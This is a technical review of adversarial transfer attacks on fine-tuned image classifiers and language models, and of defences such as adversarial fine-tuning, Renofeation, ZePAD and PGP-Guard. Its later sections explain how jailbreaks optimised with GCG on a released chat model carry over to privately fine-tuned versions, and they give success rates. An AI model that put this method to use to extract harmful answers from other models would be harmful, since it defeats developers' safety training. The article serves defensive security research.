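The experiments with fresh weights favour the features account. Ilyas and colleagues checked whether their altered datasets simply encoded the original model's weights. In a related experiment, they built each image to match a standard network's features, and networks with other architectures gave the same results.

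*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reports an experiment close to the second one in the table, comparing attacks between pairs of ImageNet-pretrained models with attacks between pairs of randomly initialised ones. On eye and radiology images, the attacks transferred substantially better between pretrained models, even when the two had different architectures and so could not have started from the same weights. On pathology images, pretraining did not improve accuracy, and attacks transferred better between the randomly initialised models. The features account would predict this if the ImageNet features were useful for the first two tasks but not the third, although three datasets are too few to establish the pattern.

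Results from distillation are more mixed. Chin and colleagues trained networks from random weights to imitate pretrained features. These networks were much easier to attack than networks with no pretraining, which similarity to the pretrained weights can't explain. But they were much harder to attack than networks that started from the pretrained weights, so inheriting the weights also mattered.

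The findings of Li and colleagues also suggest that the backbone itself matters, not only the images it learned from. If supervised and self-supervised networks share few adversarial examples, attacks made on a self-supervised model shouldn't normally work well against a supervised classifier. Yet *Downstream Transfer Attack* was highly effective against classifiers that started from MAE, a self-supervised backbone, and were fully fine-tuned with labels. Those classifiers probably inherited the weakness through their starting weights. But some of the difference may come from the method of attack, since the attacks on MAE targeted its internal features, while Li and colleagues attacked the output of a linear head.

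Long fine-tuning would be the simplest way to separate the two explanations. In Ban and Dong's single run, the attack grew more effective with training, but they did not measure how far the weights moved or whether the features the attack exploited were helping the classifier, so the run doesn't show which explanation is right.

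## Can the vulnerability be removed during pretraining or fine-tuning?

Developers can reduce the vulnerability a great deal, but no experiment has shown that a defence removes it. Some defences make a network harder to fool with any small perturbation. Others only make it different from the public model, so that perturbations made on that model no longer work. Studies of the first group usually report white-box attacks, studies of the second report attacks from the public model, and few report both.

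If no perturbation within the budget changes a model's answer for an image, then no perturbation made on the public backbone within that budget can change it either. A model's accuracy under transferred attacks is therefore at least as high as its true white-box accuracy with the same budget. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model might classify 90% of images correctly under attacks made on the public backbone and none under attacks made on its own weights.

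However, researchers can't measure the true white-box accuracy. The attack they run may miss perturbations that would have worked, so the measured accuracy can be too high.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on clean images, while adversarial training minimises

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(h(f(x + δ)), y) ]

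where δ stays within the budget. For each batch of images, the developer runs a few PGD steps to raise the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Someone who has done this for ImageNet can publish the backbone for others to adapt. The attacker can download it too, but this defence doesn't depend on secrecy.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on the original task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network classified 77.37% of ImageNet images correctly after ordinary training and 66.12% after adversarial training. But averaged over twelve downstream datasets, the best adversarially trained backbones reached 73.5% clean accuracy with head-only tuning, compared with 68.5% for the best ordinary ones. With full fine-tuning, the figures were 87.3% and 86.5%.

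More than half of the head-only gain came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The robust backbones also had a slight advantage because they had an extra setting to tune, the perturbation budget used in pretraining. On the ten other datasets, the budget that gave the best clean accuracy was about ten times smaller than on CIFAR. A developer who picks a robust backbone for its clean accuracy may therefore get one that resists only very small perturbations.

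### When a backbone's robustness carries over

Nern and colleagues prove a limit on how much an attack can harm a linear head on an unchanged backbone. For the usual classification loss, the average rise in loss is at most

2 · max over i of ‖Wᵢ‖ · average over x of [ max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ]

where Wᵢ is the head's row of weights for class i. The argument is short:

1. The loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any class score.
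2. The score for class i changes by Wᵢ times the feature displacement.
3. That product can't exceed the length of Wᵢ times the length of the displacement.

They call the last factor in the bound the adversarial sensitivity score. It needs no labels, so a developer can estimate it on downstream images before training a head. They did this for a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet:

| Images | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under white-box attack (%) |
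|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.27 | – | – |
| Intel Image (photographs of places) | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92 | 16 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.2 | 87 | 0 |

The backbone was robust on photographs like those in its pretraining set, but not on small images enlarged to the same size. This weakness shows up in the sensitivity score but not in the clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, which is high.

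The score isn't a guarantee, though, because the attack that Nern and colleagues use to search for the largest displacement may not find it. The theory is also conservative for individual images. Their criterion for a robust answer, which compares the displacement with the margin between class scores, held for 56.2% of the Intel images, while the attack failed on 85.3%, including every image that met the criterion.

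The bound assumes that the backbone stays fixed. Fully fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-100 backbone on ordinary CIFAR-10 images gave 94.2% clean accuracy but only 3.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.9% and 42.2% when only the head was tuned. The robust ImageNet backbone showed the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was 15.8% with head-only tuning and 38.4% with full fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore remove nearly all of a backbone's robustness or add some, so the developer has to measure robustness after fine-tuning.

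All of these are white-box results. *Downstream Transfer Attack* provides the main evidence about attacks made on a robust public backbone. Its attack caused far fewer errors when the developer had started from such a backbone.

### Adversarial fine-tuning and the initial head

A developer can also use adversarial examples during fine-tuning. Hua, Gu and colleagues, in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2024), tested whether this can make up for an ordinary backbone. It couldn't with head-only tuning, where accuracy under PGD stayed below 5% on both datasets they tried. With adapters and other methods that train few weights, accuracy stayed below 20% on Caltech256, a set of everyday objects. Full fine-tuning was the best method for an ordinary backbone, but it still did worse than it did with a robust one. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on far more images,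 didn't help either.

They then started from robust backbones and looked at the head. Kumar and colleagues had shown that full fine-tuning from a random head distorts the pretrained features. With a robust backbone, the distortion can also damage robustness. Hua and colleagues therefore train in two stages:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train a linear head on adversarial examples.
2. Starting with that head, continue adversarial training on the whole network or on small adapters.

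The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a ten-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. All three methods use adversarial examples during fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Head only (%) | Whole network, random head (%) | Whole network, trained head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR100 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
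| Caltech256 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
| Birds | 69.88 / 24.56 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Dogs | 91.55 / 45.45 | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.57 |

The trained head raised average accuracy under attack by 6.2 points, but by only about 2.6 points when the Dogs dataset is excluded. The second stage apparently had almost no effect on Dogs, where the result is nearly identical to training the head alone. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so some of the test images may have been in the backbone's pretraining data.

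Starting from a head trained on clean images gave part of the benefit of a robust head, but how much depended on the dataset. On Caltech256, it gave 52.85% accuracy under attack, more than half of the robust head's improvement over a random head. On CIFAR10, it gave 59.34%, hardly better than a random head. A robust head also didn't always help when the second stage trained only part of the network. On Birds, tuning only the bias terms (the constants added in each layer) gave 29.88% with a random head and 25.70% with a robust one.

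Measured robustness also depends on the attack. On Dogs, the fully fine-tuned model with the trained head kept 45.57% accuracy under PGD but only 30.9% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Hua and colleagues suggest that the backbone lacked robustness at this budget because its pretraining used perturbations of only 4/255. At 4/255, the same model kept 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Nobody has measured how much damage examples made on the public robust backbone would do. If AutoAttack's figures are close to the truth, these examples could not do much more damage than AutoAttack did at the same budget, but they might do less.

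### Making adversarial fine-tuning cheaper

Adversarial fine-tuning is slow because each update requires several extra passes through the network. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) found that full fine-tuning on Caltech256 took 2.26 hours ordinarily and 13.50 hours with seven-step PGD adversarial training. Training only the head took 0.71 hours without PGD and 11.98 hours with it, so updating fewer weights saved little time when PGD was used.

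They replaced PGD with FGSM, which takes one step. In adversarial training from scratch, this often causes catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist FGSM and suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. When they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it ended with almost no accuracy under PGD.

Fine-tuning from a robust backbone was much more stable. Averaged over five datasets and four ways of tuning a Swin transformer, at a budget of 8/255:

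| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 81.4 | 44.1 |
| FGSM, one step | 82.6 | 42.7 |

FGSM took about a quarter of the time and, at 4/255, lost only 0.39 points of accuracy under PGD. On Dogs and Flowers, the average differences under AutoAttack were also no more than half a point, so the FGSM models' robustness was not limited to weak attacks. These tests used 1,000 images per dataset.

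Full fine-tuning with FGSM overfit catastrophically at 16/255, while head-only tuning remained stable up to 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that head-only tuning prevents the overfitting because it can't change the backbone's features. They report the highest test-set robustness reached at any point in training, which slightly overstates the robustness of both methods.

They also repeated the two-stage method of Hua and colleagues on Dogs. The trained head raised accuracy under PGD from 24.48% to 36.56%, a large gain, though smaller than in the original experiment. Using FGSM in both stages cut the total time from 749 minutes to 182 and gave an accuracy of 35.34%.

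The study greatly reduces the compute needed for a known defence, but only for developers who can find a robust backbone for their task. It doesn't test FGSM fine-tuning from an ordinary backbone, or attacks crafted on the public backbone.

### Imitating the backbone with fresh weights

In 2020, Chin and colleagues took a different approach. They wanted a network as accurate as a fine-tuned one, but as hard to attack from the public model as one without pretraining. Their method, Renofeation, discards the pretrained weights and keeps the pretrained network only as a teacher:

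1. Give a new network random weights.
2. Train it on the downstream labels, with an added penalty for features that differ from the pretrained network's.
3. Randomly drop 10% of the features during training, so that the new network can't copy the old one too exactly.
4. Average the weights from many points late in training.

The penalty is

λ Σ ‖f′ₖ(x) − fₖ(x)‖²

where fₖ and f′ₖ are the old and new networks' features after layer k, the sum runs over several layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Steps 3 and 4 deliberately make the imitation less precise. On Dogs they raised the average mismatch from 0.70 to 1.00 and lowered attack success from 37.93% to 9.83%. Lowering λ instead did not achieve the same result.

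The table compares Renofeation with other ways of training a ResNet-18, averaged over five datasets. DELTA fine-tunes the pretrained network with a similar penalty.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Success of attack from the public model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6 | 56.5 |
| DELTA | 83.0 | 74.3 |
| DELTA with adversarial training | 81.7 | 54.7 |
| The same, with steps 3 and 4 | 83.2 | 33.4 |
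| Renofeation | 81.7 | 6.9 |
| No pretraining | 67.9 | 5.5 |

On average, Renofeation was as accurate as full fine-tuning and about one point less accurate than DELTA. On Dogs, it was 6 to 8 points less accurate than DELTA on each of four architectures. Chin and colleagues suggest that the 12,000 dog photographs used for training may not be enough to recover what the pretrained network had learned from ImageNet, which includes those same photographs. With a third of the training data, the average gap between Renofeation and DELTA grew to 2.7 points. Renofeation also took 90,000 training steps, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning.

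The comparison with adversarial training is less informative than it looks. Chin and colleagues used only three PGD steps, started from an ordinary backbone, and did not state the perturbation budget used in training. The attack could change pixel values by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, about thirteen times the 8/255 that Hua and colleagues used. Adversarial training at the usual perturbation budgets gives no protection against changes of that size.

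Chin and colleagues did not test the finished networks against white-box attacks, and there is little reason to expect Renofeation to resist them. Random starting weights make a network different from the public model but do not make it robust. For example, the photograph classifiers that Zhang, Sang and colleagues trained from scratch lost most of their accuracy under AutoAttack.

They also tested only one attack, which tries to make the first of the backbone's final features very large. An attacker who knew about Renofeation could, for example, train a new network to imitate the public backbone on similar images and compute perturbations on that copy. Because Renofeation also trains a network to imitate the backbone, the copy and the defended model might share weaknesses that the backbone doesn't have.

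### Combining several backbones

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, published in February 2026, describes a defence called ZePAD that adds components instead of changing one network. It combines three backbones, each with its own head:

- two public backbones, pretrained by different self-supervised methods and then fine-tuned on adversarial examples
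- one backbone that the developer trains from scratch on clean local images

The adversarial fine-tuning trains the network to classify altered images correctly and to keep the distances between their features similar to the distances between the clean images' features. In the printed algorithm, a noise generator makes the altered images once, before this fine-tuning starts. Ordinary adversarial training is a harder test because it keeps making new altered images against the network's current weights.

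Each branch outputs a probability for every class. If mᵢ is branch i's highest probability, its confidence is

cᵢ = mᵢ · exp(3(mᵢ − 0.5))

and its share of the vote is cᵢ divided by the sum of the three confidences. If one branch has a highest probability of 0.9 and the others 0.5, their confidences are about 2.99, 0.5 and 0.5, so the first branch gets 75% of the vote. The idea is that the local branch will be more confident on clean images and the other two on adversarial ones.

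The main tests used universal patterns from AdvEncoder with a budget of 10/255. The undefended baseline was apparently a single public backbone with a new head. The averages below cover eleven pretraining methods and six downstream datasets, and each downstream dataset was also used for fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Clean, baseline (%) | Clean, ZePAD (%) | Attacked, baseline (%) | Attacked, ZePAD (%) |
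|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 32.0 | 77.4 |
| ImageNet | 64.2 | 88.9 | 24.1 | 74.9 |

The large gain in clean accuracy mostly reflects a weak baseline. On house numbers, ZePAD scored 94.6% and the baseline 66.4%, but all three of ZePAD's backbones had been trained on house numbers, and apparently none of the baseline's had. Full fine-tuning of a single backbone would be a fairer comparison. The baseline was already strong when pretraining and testing both used CIFAR10, and there ZePAD gained only 0.23 points on average and lost 3.83 with one of the eleven backbones. The claim of "zero sacrifice" therefore holds on average in that case, but not for every backbone.

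The researchers also claim that one round of adversarial fine-tuning protects later tasks. In their results, the protection carries over, but much of it is lost. After fine-tuning on CIFAR10, ZePAD had 59.5% accuracy under attack on house numbers, compared with 13.1% for the baseline and 87.0% for ZePAD fine-tuned on house numbers.

The ZePAD paper compares its defence with Gen-AF, the defence from *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. On STL10, with a SimCLR backbone pretrained on ImageNet, Gen-AF reached 68.69% accuracy on clean images and 62.28% under the AdvEncoder attack, while ZePAD reached 82.07% and 73.26%. The paper states that Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy from 81.99%, but its results for the same backbone and dataset give only 66.14% without a defence, and Gen-AF did not lower clean accuracy relative to that figure.

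In one experiment on ANIMALS10, accuracy under attack was 35.46% for the baseline, 59.40% for three combined backbones without adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.71% for the full defence. This suggests that about three-fifths of the improvement came from adding backbones that the attack was not designed for.

### Did ZePAD face an attacker who knew about it?

The defense partly removed the vulnerability. In the setting the researchers call white-box, the attacker knows which two public backbones the developer chose but doesn't compute gradients through the fine-tuned backbones, local branch, heads and voting rule together. By the usual definition, this is still an attack from public models.

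Average accuracy under attack was 77.4% whether the attacker knew one of the public backbones or both. The two experiments used different pairs of backbones, so they aren't exactly comparable. Still, a capable attacker should do better with more information, so the result suggests that AdvEncoder didn't use it well. Knowing both backbones did help on ImageNet20, a set of 20 ImageNet classes, where average accuracy fell from 62.5% to 52.4% and was only 30.8% for one pair of backbones.

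An attacker with full access could raise the loss of the combined output directly, because the voting rule is smooth and has usable gradients. Fooling one branch might be enough if the attacker could make it very confident in a wrong answer. The developers expect adversarial images to make the local branch less confident, as happened in their tests against AdvEncoder. But Rezaei and Liu had already made a face classifier more than 99% confident in wrong answers, so an attacker can sometimes control the confidence as well as the class.

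At least four of the five attacks tested against ZePAD applied the same perturbation to every image, and perturbations computed separately for each image are usually stronger. Average accuracy on CIFAR10 also fell from 79.5% to 57.8% when the perturbation budget rose from 10/255 to 16/255.

### Why a secret backbone is weak protection

The ZePAD researchers argue that an attacker would find it extremely difficult to identify which two backbones a developer had chosen from the many available. This secrecy makes an attack harder but doesn't make the classifier more robust. Anyone who learns the choice, from a job advertisement or a former employee, can attack the classifier as before.

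The attacker may also be able to identify the public model behind a classifier by testing it with a fingerprinting attack, although these attacks work less well after extensive retraining. Otherwise, the attacker can guess. Suppose a developer chose one of ten popular backbones, and an attack works 75% of the time with the right one and never with the others. A single guess succeeds 7.5% of the time, but an attacker who can submit one version of the image for each backbone succeeds 75% of the time. The attacker might not need the right backbone, since the targeted attack of Lei and colleagues often succeeded against separately trained ones.

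A defence can block one known attack and still leave the network open to others, because different attacks target different parts of the network. Ban and Dong's pattern targets early layers, AdvEncoder targets the final features, and some newer attacks disturb attention.

### What a convincing test would include

None of these defences has good evidence on all three measures.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | White-box accuracy | Against examples made on the public backbone |
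|---|---|---|---|
| Robust backbone with a linear head (Nern and colleagues) | 91% on Intel Image, 87% on Fashion-MNIST | 85% and 0% | not tested |
| Robust backbone and initial head (Hua and colleagues) | 84% | 46% under PGD at 8/255 | not tested |
| FGSM fine-tuning of a robust backbone (Zhao and Bagchi) | 83% | 43% under PGD at 8/255 | not tested |
| Renofeation (Chin and colleagues) | 82% | not tested | fooled on 7% of images at 0.4 |
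| ZePAD | 89% | not tested on the whole system | 75–77% accuracy at 10/255 |

A convincing test would fill every column for the same models and the same budgets. It would also need:

- **A fair baseline.** The undefended model should be the most accurate one that the developer could have made by ordinary fine-tuning.
- **A white-box attack on the whole system.** This should include every branch and the rule that combines them, and use AutoAttack as well as PGD. Accuracy should fall to almost zero when the budget becomes very large. If it doesn't, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons.
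- **Several attacks from the public backbone.** These should target early and late features, use both universal and image-specific perturbations, and aim for both targeted and untargeted errors.
- **An attacker who knows the recipe.** They should build their own defended copies from the same public backbones and similar data, then compute perturbations on those copies.
- **An independent model.** Without one, nobody can tell whether the remaining errors come from the shared backbone or from weaknesses common to most networks.

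Researchers should count an image as safe only if none of the attacks changes the model's prediction. If transferred perturbations change predictions that the white-box attack did not, the accuracy measured under the white-box attack was too high, as in the 2020 comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

For now, the defense with the best evidence is to start with a robust backbone pretrained on similar images and then apply adversarial fine-tuning. Even then, the average results of Hua and colleagues imply that a white-box attacker with a budget of 8/255 can get the model to misclassify more than half of all images.

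## Do fine-tuned language models inherit weaknesses in the same way?

Fine-tuned language models seem to inherit weaknesses from their pretrained models, but the evidence is newer than for images and harder to interpret. Adversarial prompts developed against a released model often work on its fine-tuned versions, usually better than prompts developed against another model. But the strongest prompts also work on many models that share no weights with the original model, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence of inheritance.

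Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. An attacker who has downloaded a released model can use it to search for jailbreaks automatically, then submit them unchanged to a private model fine-tuned from it. The main test of this attack is in *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, December 2025).

### Earlier attacks on text classifiers

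Text classifiers are closer to the image case, because they add a head with a fixed set of labels to a public backbone. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) describes attacks designed to make classifiers built on public text models such as BERT choose a particular class. It reports that the attacks withstood several defences, including fine-tuning and adversarial training.

*LinkPrompt* (2024) searched for natural-sounding universal triggers, which are short strings that make a model misclassify many different texts. Tan and colleagues cite it as evidence that adversarial text made using a public model also fools classifiers fine-tuned from that model.

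Neither result shows that jailbreaks would transfer too. A classifier always picks one of its labels, so an attacker only has to change which one. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's tendency to refuse, which fine-tuning might strengthen or weaken.

### Eight released models and their fine-tuned versions

Tan and colleagues took eight released chat models, most with 7 or 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one separately on each of five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The fine-tuning was light, with one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.00001. The resulting 40 models still refused nearly all harmful requests when asked plainly.

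The researchers then used GCG, a standard automated method, to make prompts for 100 harmful requests on each released model. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. A prompt counts towards the transfer success rate only if it works on both the released model and the fine-tuned one. The last column gives results for a stronger method that Tan and colleagues developed.

| Released model | GCG on the released model (%) | GCG transfer to fine-tuned versions (%) | GCG directly on fine-tuned versions (%) | Stronger method, transfer (%) |
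|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 24.4 | 47.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 17.2 | 43.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 85.6 |

Transfer rates with GCG ranged from 9.4% to 39.6%, compared with 29.6% to 70.2% when the attacker had direct access to the fine-tuned model. The transfer rates look low partly because GCG often failed even on the released model. Of the prompts that worked on the released model, 36% to 56% also worked on the fine-tuned versions.

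Fine-tuning barely changed GCG's average success rate when it attacked a model directly, which was 48% on the released models and 50% on the fine-tuned ones. But more than half of the prompts that broke a released model failed on its fine-tuned versions, so even light fine-tuning changed which prompts worked.

On all eight models, the stronger method's transferred prompts succeeded more often than GCG did with direct access, so the direct-access rates are not an upper limit on transfer. This result mainly shows that the direct attack was weak, as single-step FGSM was in the 2020 image experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

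The judge was also somewhat lenient. Two people checked 50 answers that the judge had counted as successes, all from one fine-tuned model. They found specific harmful content in 37 of them, while the other 13 were vague or incomplete.

### How much depends on the matching source?

To compare unrelated models, Tan and colleagues also tried each model's GCG prompts on the fine-tuned versions of the others. They report that prompts from a fine-tuned model's own base model consistently worked better, but they show the results only as a heat map.

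One baseline used prompts made jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, another model built from Llama 2. These prompts worked 40.2% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, and between 1.4% and 21.8% of the time on fine-tuned versions of the six models from outside the Llama 2 family. They worked only 0.6% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, although the same company had trained both Llama 2 models in much the same way. The larger model was harder to break in general, but the size of the gap suggests that sharing weights matters much more than coming from the same developer.

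Image attacks adapted to text gave little improvement. Ban and Dong's attack reached only 1.8% to 11.0%, and one designed for models that take both images and text as input did about as well as GCG.

The stronger method depended less on the matching source, and the gap between matching and mismatched sources was often small. Its prompts had success rates of 62% to 83% on models fine-tuned from the source they were made on. When Tan and colleagues tried the prompts on models fine-tuned from a different source for the same task, many of the rates were still above 60%. Prompts made on Llama 2 13B were an exception, averaging about 37% on versions of other models.

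In one reported case that seems to break the pattern, prompts made on Qwen 7B worked better on a version of DeepSeek than on a version of Qwen. This is weak evidence about inheritance because the two targets were not equally easy to break. One existing method succeeded on every request when it attacked the DeepSeek versions directly. A fairer comparison would keep the target fixed and change the source model.

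*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers an explanation of transfer that doesn't require shared weights. It found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer when it was strong on the source model and the two models represented text in similar ways. A fine-tuned model usually represents text much like the pretrained model it came from, so this account also predicts good transfer between the two, but as one case of a general pattern. The paper also warns that weak judges greatly overstate transfer.

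The stronger method also had the advantage of using four fine-tuned versions of a released model as guides when attacking a fifth. An attacker could realistically do the same by downloading fine-tuned models or making some. The success rate against a version of Llama 2 7B was still 59% with only one guide, compared with 67% with three. However, the guides and the target were all fine-tuned with the same procedure, so the prompts may have partly exploited its typical effects. The GCG results are therefore a cleaner test of what an attacker can do with the released model alone.

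### Can the released model predict which prompts will transfer?

Tan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the released model's hidden states whether a jailbreak would transfer to fine-tuned versions. A hidden state is the list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes a prompt, and it plays the same role as the features in an image model.

They trained the probes on results from four fine-tuned versions and tested them on the fifth. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose through the early layers and stayed at about 75% or higher from around the 15th layer. It remained at that level when the fifth version was fine-tuned on mathematics and the other four were not. The researchers conclude that the released model's hidden states already contain information about which prompts will transfer.

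That may be true, but the probe could be detecting only whether a prompt works on the released model. Its label is positive only if a prompt works on both the released and fine-tuned models. The paper describes the probe as judging prompts that already work on the released model, but the steps it lists don't remove the ones that fail there. If those prompts stayed in, a probe could do well without any information about fine-tuning.

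Out of 100 GCG prompts, 45 work on the released Llama 2 7B, and about 24 of those also work on a fine-tuned version. A probe that detected only whether a prompt works on the released model would correctly classify all 24 prompts that transfer and 55 of the roughly 76 that don't. Its accuracy at predicting transfer would be about 86% on a test set with equal numbers of each.

Even if the researchers removed the failures, the probe might only detect strong jailbreaks that would work on most models. They could test whether the probe predicts success equally well on unrelated models.

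A correlation also doesn't show that the pattern causes transfer. Two nonlinear probes predicted transfer more accurately than the linear one (82.7% and 80.5%, compared with 77.4%). But when they were used to guide the stronger method, its prompts transferred only 3% and 2% of the time, compared with 69% with the linear probe. A probe's predictive accuracy was a poor indicator of whether an attack could use what it had found.

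An experiment that varied how much the attack relied on the linear probes gives better evidence than a correlation. Giving the probes more weight raised transfer to one version of Llama 2 7B from 56% to 66%, which suggests that they found something useful. There was no matching test on unrelated models, so the experiment doesn't show that the useful pattern is specific to fine-tuned relatives.

### Adapters and further preference training

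Tan and colleagues tested the stronger method after other kinds of adaptation, using the general Alpaca dataset in each case. Average transfer over the eight models was almost the same with low-rank adapters (77.0%) as with full fine-tuning (75.1%).

In the ImageNet experiment of *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, by contrast, full fine-tuning protected far more than adapters did. The language models' weights may have changed too little for the choice of method to matter, since full fine-tuning was one pass at a low learning rate. But when the researchers tried other learning rates and numbers of passes on Llama 2 7B, transfer was largely stable. They report no such test with GCG, so it isn't clear whether weaker prompts would survive longer training as well.

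They also gave the fine-tuned models further preference training, which rewards answers that people would be likely to prefer. Transfer fell on all eight models, by 5 to 13 percentage points, to an average of 66.9%. This was a fairly mild test because the training penalised models for moving too far from their earlier behaviour. The training also used a general reward model, and a developer who trained specifically against jailbreaks might get a larger reduction.

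For models with 70 billion weights, the researchers tested only low-rank adapters and found transfer of between 52% and 64%. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning at this size might give a different result.

### Did the weakness come from pretraining?

The paper calls its eight source models "pretrained", but their developers had already trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak found on such a model may exploit a gap in its safety training that light fine-tuning leaves in place. The experiment therefore shows that weaknesses in a released chat model can survive fine-tuning, but not that they began in pretraining.

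Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested the role of pretraining more directly. They used 75 public base models with a billion weights each and no safety training, which came from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 mixtures of training data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They then collected 20 answers to each of 3,212 existing jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 finished models, and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

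For each pair of models, the table shows how strongly prompts' success on one model correlated with their success on the other, after correcting for random variation in the answers. The last column shows what share of the prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model also did so on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over (%) |
|---|---|---|
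| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0 |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7 |

Models from the same pretraining run agreed most for all 25 data mixtures. This is good evidence that pretraining helps determine which jailbreaks will work, even though the models learn to refuse only later. Sharing the data mattered much less than sharing the run. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same starting weights and data order, small differences in computation alone lowered the average correlation to 0.844. The agreement therefore seems to come from sharing the trained weights, as in the comparison between the two sizes of Llama 2.

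In the last column, 61% of reliable jailbreaks carried over between models that did not share a pretraining run. Sharing one raised that figure by about 14 percentage points, so most of the jailbreaks that transferred would have done so without it.

The experiment only partly tests the attack in *One Leak Away*. Chang and colleagues used existing prompts and did not optimise any on the base models. Models from the same run also went through the same safety training, while a private developer would fine-tune on different data. The largest models had only a billion weights, although the pattern also appeared at 150 million and 300 million. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but human labels on four of the models showed the same kind of gap.

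### Later tests and newer models

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments in *One Leak Away*. The closest follow-up, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, August 2026), has some of the same authors. It studied merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned versions without more training. Prompts made on some merged models worked on others from the same source 61.3% to 89.1% of the time. Transfer between different sources was much weaker.

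The same prompts were much less effective on the individual fine-tuned models that were merged. In *One Leak Away*, individual models were highly vulnerable, but to a different method. The high rates in either paper therefore don't apply to every prompt and every kind of derived model.

Research on fingerprinting language models with harmless prompts provides more independent support. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), Hu, Jiang and colleagues optimised prompts on five base models and tested them on about 700 versions that others had trained further or compressed. They identified most of the related models and almost never misidentified an unrelated model as related. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier fingerprint that uses the same kind of optimised text as GCG and survives minor changes to the model.

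These results show that fine-tuned models can inherit a response to an optimised prompt that is specific to their source model. But fingerprinting requires only a consistent preference for certain tokens, added up over several prompts. Getting a model to abandon a refusal and write a full harmful answer is much harder, so the high detection rates are weak evidence of how often jailbreaks transfer.

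Tests on 2026 models have measured transfer between different models, not from a model to its own fine-tuned versions. *JailBound* (November 2026) created prompts on Qwen2.5 14B and tested them on other systems. On average, they worked 24.0% to 50.2% of the time on four Llama models and 35.5% to 49.8% on three smaller Qwen2.5 models. The newer Qwen3.5 9B was among the most vulnerable. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the least vulnerable, but the experiments don't show whether that is because of their training, extra filters or something else. Rates near 50% on models from another family again show that substantial transfer can occur without a shared source.

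### A defence that rearranges the weights

Tan and colleagues propose a defence called PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly alters the released model's weights without changing its answers. This is meant to make the fine-tuned model represent text differently from the public one, so that prompts made on the public model stop working. In their tests, average transfer with the stronger method fell from 75.9% to 26.1%. The best existing defence left it between 48% and 67%, depending on the source model.

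The defence makes two changes. One reorders the hidden units in each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Such a block computes

W₂ σ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂

where u is the input and σ acts on each number separately. If P is a reordering, the developer replaces W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The two reorderings cancel, so the block's output is unchanged.

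The algebra implies that this change alone can't protect the model, although the paper doesn't discuss the point. Let Θ be all the weights and TΘ the same weights after reordering. The two models compute the same function, so they have the same loss, and the gradient is simply reordered too. With learning rate η, one step of training gives

TΘ − η∇L(TΘ) = T(Θ − η∇L(Θ))

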